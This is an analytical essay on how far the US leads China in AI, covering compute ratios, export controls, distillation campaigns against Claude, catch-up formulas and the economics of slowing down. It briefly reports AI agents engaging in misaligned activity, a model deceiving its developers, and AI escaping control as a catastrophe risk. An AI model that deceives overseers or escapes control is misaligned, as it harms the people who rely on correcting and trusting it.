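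Renting chips seems to have mattered a lot for the best Chinese models. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand. IFP gives this as an example of legal access through a cloud service, whereas McGuire describes the chips as banned. Both could be right, since a ban on exporting a chip to China doesn't necessarily stop a data centre in Thailand from renting it to a Chinese customer.

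The US Commerce Department has since tightened the rules on renting chips. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind if American labs also block distillation. If Chinese labs lose their rented chips, the ratio of 16 to 1 will rise too.

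China's own chips can't fill the gap soon. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese chipmakers can't get the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and struggle to mass-produce the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to AI chips. Epoch AI notes that the links between chips are another weakness, because chips waste much of their power during training when they have to wait for data. Huawei's newer system for connecting chips has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's.

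Epoch says that Chinese hardware is catching up, while Anthropic says the compute gap is widening. Both can be true, because Huawei's chip designs can improve quickly while Nvidia's output grows even faster. Labs also need time to switch to Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, which means rewriting software it built for Nvidia's.

IFP thinks the American compute advantage could exceed 100 to 1 if Congress closed the remaining gaps in export controls. One bill, the MATCH Act, would push for China-wide controls on deep ultraviolet immersion machines, an older type of chipmaking equipment that Chinese factories still buy. Another would require chips to verify their location, to make smuggling harder. IFP expects such an advantage to add only several months to the lead, because each additional month requires multiplying compute.

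Chinese labs are also short of money. The country's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. Chan told Congress that Chinese startups are held back by limited capital as well as by export controls. So even if the US lifted its controls tomorrow, Chinese labs couldn't match American spending on chips.

### How a follower gains from the leader

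Distillation is the best-known form of what ChinaTalk calls "drafting", or saving compute by coming second. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that a developer who distils a stronger model can target particular skills by choosing what to ask it and how often. Distillation has many legitimate uses. Companies distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and OpenAI sells tools that let business customers do something similar. The dispute is about adversarial distillation, in which a company uses a competitor's model without permission to build a rival product.

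Distillation has become more valuable because American labs have changed how they train. They now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem repeatedly, and training strengthens whatever worked. This takes a lot of compute because most attempts fail. A follower that collects the successful answers can skip much of the trial and error.

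A follower also saves by using methods that others have already tested, as DeepSeek did after OpenAI released o1. Epoch AI compares such cases to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after the first. In biology, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with little public information. Methods spread through published papers, company blog posts, gossip, and researchers who change jobs.

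Better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares the training compute of models that reached the same score at different dates. The median estimate is that the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. A weighted average, which relies on the author's judgment about which scores to trust, gives about 60-fold. The author expects a fall of about 20-fold over the coming year. These figures probably include some gains from distillation, since later models may have learned from earlier ones.

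Training materials get cheaper too. Frontier labs pay high prices for new datasets and for reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. ChinaTalk says suppliers often sell the same material more widely a few months later, at much lower prices. In its example, one of two identical labs waits, gets the same training for a tenth of the price, and can spend the savings on something else.

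China could also steal a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. That would give it the model itself, whereas distillation uses only the model's answers. IFP says that well-resourced state hackers can already steal weights and that AI companies can't stop them. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as a rival could take much of it overnight. China would still need chips, which it lacks, to run a stolen model, but if the model could automate AI research, China could use it to help develop a successor.

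### The distillation campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of breaching its terms of service by distilling its Claude models. According to Toner's (2026) summary of the accusation for a Senate committee, the companies used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges. OpenAI and Google have also reported distillation by Chinese firms. According to Just Security, OpenAI claims that DeepSeek employees wrote software to get round its access restrictions and collect the outputs of American models.

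Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and 3.4 million to Moonshot, which leaves very few for DeepSeek, the most famous of the three companies. MiniMax concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software largely on its own.

Anthropic's September report covered five Chinese firms and more than 180 million exchanges over five months, according to Hindustan Times. ChinaTalk attributes 151 million of them to Alibaba, which targeted software engineering and long tasks, and adds that Xiaomi harvested its customers' coding sessions. The total is about 11 times the one in Anthropic's February report. Some of the increase could reflect better detection, and the two reports may cover periods of different lengths. The counts also depend on Anthropic's judgment of which customers were distilling,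 and Tom's Hardware notes that several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress. Interconnected, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese labs, including the three that Anthropic accused in February, objects that commentators blamed the whole country for what three companies had done.

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide more of their models' reasoning from users and look harder for suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI had people try to recover its models' hidden reasoning, and it says their success rate fell from 54% to under 1%. The measures might cost Anthropic 5 to 7% of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times.

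These are the companies' own figures, and they can't include distillation that goes undetected, so the true reduction could be smaller. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. ChinaTalk reports that a large grey market in China resells access to Claude. It also says coding is especially hard to protect, because a customer who uses a model to write software has to see the software and the steps the model takes on the customer's machine, even if the reasoning stays hidden. A distiller can then run the code to see whether it works. Coding is the skill that matters most for automating AI research, and ChinaTalk thinks it is also where Chinese labs have gained most from drafting.

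### How many months drafting is worth

IFP has made the best-known estimate of how much China gains from distillation, and ChinaTalk explains its reasoning. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, IFP estimates that the 16-to-1 compute ratio between the top US and Chinese labs should give the US a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates that distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months, leaving about 6.5 months, close to Epoch's average of seven.

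IFP's estimate that a 16 to 1 compute advantage gives a 13-month lead treats each doubling of compute as worth a little over three months. MIRI's figures provide a rough comparison. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 16-fold a year, a lab with a sixteenth of the compute can reach that capability a year late. If it falls 60-fold, the lab is only eight months late. IFP's published report says that training may be becoming at least 10 times more efficient a year, and a 10-fold rate would give a lag of about 14 months. Thirteen months is therefore plausible but near the top of the 8 to 14 month range. Scott Alexander assumes that a 10 to 1 advantage is worth one to two years, which would make a 16 to 1 advantage worth 14 to 29 months.

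The result also depends on the size of the US chip advantage. If each doubling still adds the same number of months, a 9 to 1 advantage would by itself put the US ahead by about ten months, so drafting would have recovered only about three. A 3.5 to 1 advantage would put it ahead by just under six months. China would then be about as far behind as its chip shortage predicts, leaving no gain to attribute to distillation. ChinaTalk's correction for unreleased models also lowers the estimate of China's gain. If the real lead is nine months and chips alone would produce a lead of 13, China has recovered four months by all methods together. ChinaTalk nevertheless suspects that drafting is worth more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one part of it.

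A gap between the predicted lead and the measured one could have many causes, so IFP needs separate evidence that distillation is the main cause. ChinaTalk calls the evidence it uses "useful (albeit scarce)" and mentions experiments that DeepSeek ran with its R1 model. In one, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. This shows that distillation can work very well, but DeepSeek was copying its own model, with full access to its reasoning, and mathematics is unusually easy to check. A lab distilling Claude gets less information and wants broader skills. Using a small model's test gain to estimate how many months China gains also requires several more assumptions.

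IFP's published report adds little support for the estimate. It puts the current lead at about eight months and says that countering distillation could add roughly seven more, "per a US industry estimate". It attributes its 10 to 1 compute ratio to forthcoming work. American AI companies want the government to act against distillation, so their estimate of the damage needs independent support. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. This is consistent with IFP's figure, but he may be drawing on the same evidence. Following the US has probably saved China at least a few months. The more precise figure of 6.5 months is a reasonable guess, and Chinese releases over the next few years will test it if countermeasures against distillation remain effective.

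### Whether Chinese labs could manage alone

Many people think these estimates give Chinese labs too little credit. The labs have produced important ideas, especially about doing more with fewer chips. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of a long text. American labs have adopted some Chinese techniques. According to 80,000 Hours, China's universities gave most of the leading AI researchers worldwide their first degrees, and a growing number of these people now stay in the country. On this view, China is close behind because it uses its chips more efficiently, and it could keep advancing without American models.

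Anson Ho of Epoch AI has replied that there is little reason to expect labs with less compute to find better software faster than labs with more. ChinaTalk reports his argument and agrees. Testing new ideas takes chips, so American labs can run more experiments, and they probably also have the best researchers. When a Chinese lab does find something, American labs can use it too, and ChinaTalk thinks American innovations far outnumber Chinese ones. Anthropic adds that a better algorithm helps a lab more if it has more chips.

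Ho's reply is convincing against the claim that China innovates faster overall, but weaker against the claim that Chinese labs are better at saving compute, because a shortage gives them more reason to look for savings. Ho also assumes that ideas keep moving in both directions. American labs learned from DeepSeek because DeepSeek published, and they would learn less if Chinese labs became secretive. Neither side has directly measured how much each country's own ideas contribute.

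Some American commentators go much further than Ho. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind since early 2025, and that this looks more like copying than independent work. But a country with fewer chips would also stay a steady distance behind without copying if it improved at the same rate. Stronger evidence of copying is that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, as Hindustan Times reports. Even that doesn't show how much they learned from American models, because the internet is now full of text from American chatbots, and any model trained on it might do the same.

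### Copying the US and overtaking it

People who worry about China often claim both that Chinese labs keep up by copying American models and that they would race ahead if American labs stopped. mtslive's *America First* points out that these claims are in tension. If Chinese progress depends on American progress, slowing American models might slow Chinese ones too, and the US might not need a treaty. The author calls this speculation and would like somebody to measure how much of each Chinese release comes from American models.

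Anthropic makes both claims in milder forms. Its paper says that Chinese labs have come close through talent, distillation and loopholes in chip controls, while Amodei warns that they will pull ahead if American labs slow down by more than their lead. These claims are compatible. Copying may have moved China several months closer without accounting for all its progress, and a lab that has to work alone will be slower but will still make progress. But it is inconsistent to assume that China depends heavily on American models when arguing for export controls, and then that it hardly needs them when arguing against a pause.

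Some Chinese AI leaders think copying has kept them in second place. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Information reported that he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House, while the Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to pass Claude. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, said in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it learned to originate as well as imitate. AI Under Heaven, which reports both men's views, compares the problem to the Soviet Union's attempt to copy American chips exactly, which left it permanently behind.

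Some labs that could have built their own training infrastructure distilled Claude instead "just to be fast", according to a former ByteDance researcher quoted in the same article. Those labs would be badly prepared to lead if American models stopped improving. But Hindustan Times suggests that American companies may come to regret cutting them off, and a lab that can no longer distil has a stronger reason to build its own infrastructure.

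## What happens to the lead when the US slows or stops

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has argued that the US is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counts, according to 80,000 Hours. A six-month pause would use up a six-month lead if Chinese labs kept their present speed after American labs stopped. But part of their speed comes from following American labs, which helps them less as they catch up. Hindustan Times compares them to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the speedboat but never overtakes it. The comparison is a little unfair because Chinese labs also do their own research. How long a paused US would stay ahead depends on how strong that research is.

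### How long China would need to catch up

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this into a formula. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that the follower advances in two ways. Its own research moves it forward by a fixed amount each month, *a*. Drafting, which Gan calls diffusion, closes a fixed share *d* of the remaining gap *G* each month. The follower's speed is therefore *a* + *dG*. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at that speed, and the drafting part fades as the gap gets smaller. The follower catches up after

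*T* = (1/*d*) × ln(1 + *dG*/*a*) months,

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, the raw lead is *G*/(*a* + *dG*) months, which is the gap divided by the follower's speed. With no drafting, both expressions come to *G*/*a*, so catch-up time equals the raw lead and Sacks's budget is correct. The more the follower relies on drafting, the longer catch-up takes compared with the raw lead.

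Gan's main example has a raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12. For catch-up to take twice as long as the raw lead, drafting must contribute about 3.9 times as much as the follower's own research at the moment of the halt, or about 80% of its progress. If the gap starts at 100 points, the formula gives this path:

| Months after the halt | Remaining gap | Monthly gain from drafting | Monthly gain from own research |
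|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project, which put the raw lead at four to eight months and estimated that China would need "approximately a year" to catch up if the US halted. The group published no calculation behind that estimate, so the figure is a judgement. The 80% is what drafting would have to contribute if the 12-month estimate is right, so it isn't evidence that drafting matters. With the same 12 months, the share would be 94% for a raw lead of four months and 58% for one of eight.

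There are two rough ways to check the one-year estimate. One uses ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American ones. If their own chips and methods would leave them that far behind, they should reach today's American level within about 13 or 14 months of a halt, even without following American labs any further. That fits a year well, although ChinaTalk's estimate relies on IFP's uncertain figure for how much distillation helps.

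The other check is less favourable. In the fuller version of Gan's model, compute grows and better AI speeds up research. Catch-up then takes a year only if the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed at the same capability. Under the rule that research speed rises with the square root of compute, a lab would reach that speed with 1.7% of the leader's compute. Top Chinese labs have about 6% of the compute of top American labs by IFP's estimate (a ratio of 16 to 1) and 29% by Parrack's (3.5 to 1). By the same rule, their own research would run at about a quarter to a half of American speed. Gan also tests stronger followers with the same six-month lag. A follower whose own research runs at 27% of the leader's speed catches up in 9.1 months, and one at 42% takes 7.6 months.

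So a catch-up time of seven to 13 months seems defensible, and 12 is near the top of that range. Even seven months is a little longer than Gan's six-month raw lead, so the US would probably have some extra time if it halted, though perhaps only a month or two.

### Slowing down without losing the lead

A leader that slows down instead of stopping keeps adding to the gap. If it moves at speed *v*, the gap changes by *v* − *a* − *dG* each month and settles at (*v* − *a*)/*d*, where the terms cancel. If the leader moves at least as fast as the follower's own research (*v* ≥ *a*), the gap settles at zero or more and the follower never overtakes it. Otherwise, the follower eventually passes the leader, unless the leader reaches the end of the takeoff period first.

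In the example in the table, the threshold is about a fifth of full speed. A leader at half speed is safely above it, but the gap still shrinks from 100 points towards 37. If the leader then stopped, the follower would catch up in just under seven months instead of the original 12. At a quarter of full speed, the follower would need about a month and a half, so the leader is still ahead but has almost no time to react if something goes wrong.

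The compute a lab needs to stay above the threshold depends heavily on the follower. In Gan's fuller model, a leader that puts half its compute into research when running at full speed could cut that share to about 0.86% and never lose the lead. If it cuts the share to 0.5% and puts a quarter of its compute into safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The threshold is this low because Gan's follower is very weak on its own.

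The US would have less room to slow down if Chinese labs were stronger. Suppose labs in both countries are equally good at research, and each spends half its compute on research when going at full speed. To keep pace, an American lab would have to spend as much compute on research as its Chinese rival. That would take about 3% of the American lab's compute if it has 16 times as much as the rival, and 14% if it has 3.5 times as much.

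The AI Futures Project proposes minimum compute shares that leave at most 5% for capability research. It assumes that safety research would advance capabilities by about as much as that 5%, for an effective share of roughly 10%. That would be enough to keep the US lead if the US had 16 times China's compute, but with 3.5 times as much, US capability research would be slower than China's.

### Cutting drafting or cutting compute

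The US could also lengthen catch-up time by slowing the follower. In Gan's model, halving the follower's drafting rate adds 2.9 months, while halving the growth of its research capacity, which comes from growth in compute, adds 1.3 months. Halving growth leaves the follower with all the chips it has today, so the effect takes time to build up, and the two results aren't a fair comparison of stopping distillation with restricting chips. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter from the start adds 1.5 months. In the simple formula, halving that speed and halving the drafting rate each add a little over four months.

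The Commerce Department's tighter rules on rented chips took effect on 19 November 2026, and some overseas data centres now need licences to serve Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites people familiar with two of those companies, Z.ai and Moonshot. Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because American labs had got better at blocking distillation, and the new rules could push the release into 2027. Moonshot has been releasing a major model every six months, but expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas chips, because it couldn't find enough computing capacity in China to replace them.

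In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains that distilled data mostly helps with post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model for particular tasks, so blocking it delays the next update. A shortage of rented chips has more effect on the big pretraining runs behind flagship models. Cutting off compute may therefore do more damage in the end, though it takes longer to work than cutting off distillation. The delay forecast for Moonshot is much longer than the 1.3 months in Gan's model because the company would lose a large part of its training compute at once.

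These are still forecasts from anonymous insiders. The Commerce Department will decide licence applications case by case, and some data centres already renting to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Moonshot is looking for chips in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models about three to four times its size. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

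### Limiting research or delaying releases

ChinaTalk considers two practical ways the US might slow down. In one, the government limits research inputs, for example by capping compute or restricting the use of AI to automate AI research. In the other, labs keep building at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it. ChinaTalk expects the US to lose a significant part of its lead, but not all of it, if research is limited. It expects release delays to leave the true gap about the same or possibly widen it.

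Limits on research slow the frontier itself, but halving compute cuts progress by less than half. IFP estimates that each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months, so a lab that halved its compute would lose about that much of its lead. Gan's formula gives a similar answer. Under the square-root rule, a lab that halves its research compute still works at about 71% of full speed, and catch-up time in the example falls from 12 months to a little over nine.

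A release delay works differently because American labs keep advancing while Chinese labs wait longer to learn from their models. Chinese labs can distil only models they have access to. In ChinaTalk's example, if learning from American models saves Chinese labs about six months and American labs hold their models for six months longer, Chinese labs lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. The public would get American models later, but Chinese models would also be delayed.

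In an example using Gan's formula, a Chinese lab is six months behind and every kind of drafting requires a released model. A six-month release delay leaves the lab with access to no model better than its own, so drafting stops. The lab then falls back until the released models are six months ahead of it again, which puts the best unreleased models 12 months ahead. If only half of drafting depends on releases, the true lead settles at about nine months. The other half would include theft and leaked research ideas, which a release delay doesn't prevent. Keeping a model inside a company for longer also gives spies more time to steal it before its release.

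Withholding a model from customers would protect it from distillation more reliably than hiding its reasoning, because customers couldn't collect its answers to train other models. ChinaTalk cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved dramatically after training on the reconstructions. mtslive speculates that American labs could slow the release of new capabilities while keeping their lead.

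Release delays have a drawback for safety, though. AI companies could still use their newest models to build the next ones, so takeoff would be no slower, and outsiders would know less about what the companies had. The AI Futures Project's proposed lag on the models used for AI research would instead lengthen takeoff. Release delays preserve the lead largely because they don't slow development. A government could combine them with limits on research, as ChinaTalk suggests, and use some of the extra lead to develop AI more slowly.

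### Whether compute matters more than the months

Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought, thinks the US has room to pace its AI development because it would keep its compute advantage even if it lost a few months of lead. He also thinks pacing might not slow development much. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. A steadier pace might have avoided some of these problems. That is plausible, but a rule that halved research for a year would cause a much longer delay than the one OpenAI had.

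His main argument is that an American lab could give up much of its research compute and still keep a lead in research speed, because 3.5 times the compute gives only about 1.9 times the speed. The lab could match its Chinese rival's research speed with 29% of the compute it now uses for research. If it used twice as much as the rival, it would still be about 1.4 times as fast and could move more than two-fifths of its research chips to safety and security.

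Parrack says an American lab that spends twice as much as its rival would increase its lead, but this is true only if the US also cuts drafting a lot. American labs already work at full speed with a larger advantage than that, and their lead over China has stayed at about seven months on average. If American labs slowed down while drafting continued, the lead would shrink and then settle at a smaller size, even if their research was still faster than China's. The US compute advantage determines how far American labs can slow down before China passes them, but it doesn't preserve the present lead.

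Parrack also argues that the US could run far more AI than China even if their models were equally good. With nine times the compute, it could run about nine times as many AI workers, including several defenders for every Chinese attacker. If China used half its compute for research and the US matched that amount, the US would have about 17 times as much left for everything else (85 units against 5, starting from 90 and 10). But if three competing American labs each matched China's research compute, the ratio would be 15 to 1. It's also unclear how far running more copies can make up for having a weaker model, since nine copies may all miss the same software flaw that a slightly better model would find.

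Estimates of the national advantage also vary. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the US 77% of compute capacity and China 12%, a ratio of about 6.4 to 1. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the US would have 14.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. That is about 3 to 1, but counting chips understates the American advantage because American chips are better on average. All of these estimates put the US well ahead, and Parrack's argument doesn't depend on the ratio being exactly nine. He lists three objections that could weaken the argument more.

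**China pools its compute.** If Beijing put all its chips into one project while American labs kept competing, the largest American project would have a much smaller compute advantage over the largest Chinese one. With the same 90 units for the US and 10 for China, an American lab with a fifth of the US total would have 18 units against China's 10, and would still do research about 1.3 times as fast. But if the Chinese project used half its compute for research, the American lab would need 28% of its own to match it. The lab would use 50% at full speed, so it could slow its research by only about a quarter without falling behind China's pace. The US government could restore most of the room to slow down by letting American labs pool their compute too, since together they would need only about 6% of it to match China.

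RAND points out that even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. A pooled Chinese project could therefore probably train one too, but this would leave less compute for serving customers and trying other approaches. Pooling would also be awkward because some Chinese labs depend on chips they rent abroad and others use a mixture of Nvidia and domestic hardware, so Beijing couldn't simply move everything into one data centre.

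**If export controls fail,** the argument is weaker. Chip sales to China could cut the American compute advantage to 2 to 1, as Scott Alexander fears. An American lab could then cut its research compute by at most half before its research became slower than China's.

Over the next year or two, the main risk to the US lead comes from Washington's decisions on export rules, because China's chipmakers will take much longer to catch up. The AI Futures Project notes that the extreme ultraviolet machines they lack come from a single company, ASML in the Netherlands. According to Astral Codex Ten, China itself expects to need ten years to catch up in chip production. A short slowdown could therefore end before Chinese chips mattered much, but Congress or the president could change the export rules during it. A government planning a slowdown would want to settle those rules first.

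**The US could lose the lead by accident.** The AI Futures Project responds that the US can speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent, but officials would have to notice in time. A single comparison between models can be wrong by about three months, and Chinese labs may start keeping their best models private. If pacing had already cut catch-up time to three months, officials could believe the US was ahead when it had just fallen behind. They would do better to set a minimum catch-up time and speed up when estimates approached it.

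Losing the lead by accident might also be temporary. In one run of Gan's model, the US stops for 36 months and China passes it, yet the US still reaches the end of the takeoff period first, less than four months after restarting. Once the Chinese labs are in front, they no longer benefit from following a leader. The result depends on Gan's assumption that China's own research is very weak, and it would offer little reassurance if China could do lasting damage while ahead.

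### Rules that could make the world less safe

A rule can reduce the danger from American AI and still increase the total danger, because Chinese AI could also escape control. Gan compares the four kinds of domestic rule in this situation, using the AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month takeoff period with a 75% chance of catastrophe from American AI at full speed. The danger consists of state hazard, which is the monthly danger of using a model of a given capability, and step hazard, which is the danger of moving to a stronger one. Safety research reduces both. In this comparison, Chinese labs keep racing and learn about safety half as fast as American labs do at full speed.

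If China didn't exist, a cap on assessed risk would lower the 75% to 65%, and a lag on the models used for AI research would lower it to 68%. With China racing, both make things worse than they would be if the US raced too:

| American policy | Chance of catastrophe | Part from American AI | Part from Chinese AI | Chance if both countries' takeoffs run to the end | Shortest catch-up time (months) |
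|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% | 9.9 |
| Risk cap | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% | 1.5 |
| Model lag | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% | 3.9 |
| Compute shares (5% research, 25% safety) | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% | 4.5 |
| 12-month pause, research chips moved to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% | 0 |

The risk cap does badly because it slows the US late. Early models are under the cap, so American labs can move quickly at first, and Chinese labs follow, helped by American progress. In Gan's model, three-quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the capability range, which takes only about three months at full speed. The cap makes that half take longer. Chinese labs then almost catch up, so both countries run very dangerous systems for a long time, and the Chinese systems have had less safety research. The model lag also slows the US late, but with a smaller effect.

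Compute shares spread the delay over the whole takeoff period. Chinese labs follow a slower leader from the beginning, and American labs do five times as much safety research as they would at full speed. The extra safety research seems to matter a lot. If American labs keep safety at its usual 5% of compute and choose the best research share, the risk falls only to 57%. Likewise, in a 12-month pause, moving the research chips to safety lowers the risk to 29%, but using them to serve customers leaves it at 71%. The simplest pause the AI Futures Project describes, with all compute serving customers, is therefore a poor way to use the time.

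The ranking depends on a strong assumption about how the danger ends. In Gan's main version, the first country to finish the takeoff period ends the danger from both, for example by using its AI to stop the other country's from causing a catastrophe. Any rule that makes the US finish later therefore keeps Chinese AI dangerous for longer. If each country's AI instead stays dangerous until that country finishes its own takeoff, the risk cap is no worse than racing and the model lag is slightly better. Compute shares are still better than either, but the pause loses most of its benefit. The claim that some rules are worse than no rules is therefore much less secure than the claim that compute shares are better than a risk cap.

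The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late, when the danger is greatest and AI systems are capable enough to help with safety research. This seems to be the opposite of Gan's advice, although the group adds that time at lower capability may be worth more if rivals can easily steal or distil American models. Gan and the group differ mainly in how closely they expect China to follow. Slowing down late is reasonable if China is well behind and can't easily copy the newest models, but dangerous if China is about to catch up. An American government that wanted to use a risk cap would therefore need to improve security at American labs first.

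Sharing safety research could also greatly reduce the danger from Chinese labs. Gan considers a scenario where both countries' takeoffs run to the end, with 7.7% of compute going to research and 25% to safety. The chance of catastrophe is 90% if Chinese labs learn about safety at half the normal American rate, and 51% if they learn at the full rate. It falls to 35% if they learn at the slower rate but also adopt half of what American labs discover. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies publish their safety research, which would help because Chinese labs could use it too.

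## Whether leading labs should be friendly with one another

Several American companies share the lead over China and compete with one another. Suppose the US is seven months ahead of China and its two best labs are two months apart. If the leading lab stops for four months to do safety work, China stays behind, but the other American lab passes it after about two months. A lab that expects this will keep going, so the seven-month lead doesn't get used for safety work. The argument for friendliness is that labs can use a shared lead for safety work only if they trust one another enough to slow down together.

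"Only" is too strong, because a law could slow every lab whether or not the labs trusted one another. But Amodei was still asking Congress for such a law at the end of November 2026, so what they can do without one matters.

"Friendly" could mean three things. A lab might mind less if a rival won. Labs might share safety information, such as how they caught a model deceiving its developers. Or they might agree to slow down together, or even merge, as they got close to very powerful AI. Labs can exchange security warnings even if their executives dislike each other. Investors or the law may prevent labs from slowing down, however well their executives get on.

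Some evidence suggests that rivalry between labs speeds up AI development. In late 2022 OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Altman told staff to rush out a competing product. ChatGPT came out two weeks later, according to four people quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic v. OpenAI*. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, also blames the split between the two companies for a race towards ever more powerful models. But OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to beat any competitor to market, so the ChatGPT story doesn't show how much personal hostility sped up the release.

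### The enmity model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known formal version of the argument. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (completely safe). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *µ* is high, capability matters a lot and a team gains little by cutting corners on safety.

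A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds. Here *e* is the enmity between teams, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own choice. The simplest case is one where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the gain is *ε* × *se*/*µ*. The cost is that its AI is more dangerous by *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The two are equal when

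*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

and the teams choose full safety if this comes to 1 or more.

With two teams and *µ* = 1, both choose a safety level of one half when enmity is 1, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. When enmity is 0.5, both choose full safety and the risk is zero.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's expected payoff in this model. The payoff is 0.25 for each of the two hostile teams, but would be 0.5 if both stayed fully safe. Neither team can bring this about alone, because once both are fully safe, each gains by being slightly less safe. An enforceable safety agreement would therefore help both teams even if they remained just as hostile.

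The model also has a case that matches the argument about spending a lead. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity *e* (up to a maximum of 1). The same lead therefore allows more safety when the runner-up minds losing less. A leader ahead by 0.2 has a safety level of 20% at an enmity of 1, 40% at 0.5, and 80% at 0.25. At an enmity of 0.5, the runner-up could overtake the leader only by dropping its own safety level to 20%, which would give it a payoff of 0.2. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.2 to it (half of 0.4), so it has no reason to race.

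The formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in all three columns. More teams usually increase it, but they can reduce it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. This is because weak teams are the ones that take risks, and they are less likely to win against a larger field.

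The teams are safest when none of them knows anything about capabilities, including its own, but this is hard to arrange when companies publish benchmark scores. In the table, public information is safer than private information when enmity is low. Reducing enmity also helps more when capabilities are public. Cutting it from 1 to 0.25 lowers the two-team risk by 44 points if everyone's capability is public, but by only 20 if it is private. By the formula for private information, the risk stays above a third however small the enmity gets, as long as it isn't zero. This is because the teams' scores are so close at very low enmity that a tiny cut in safety can win the race.

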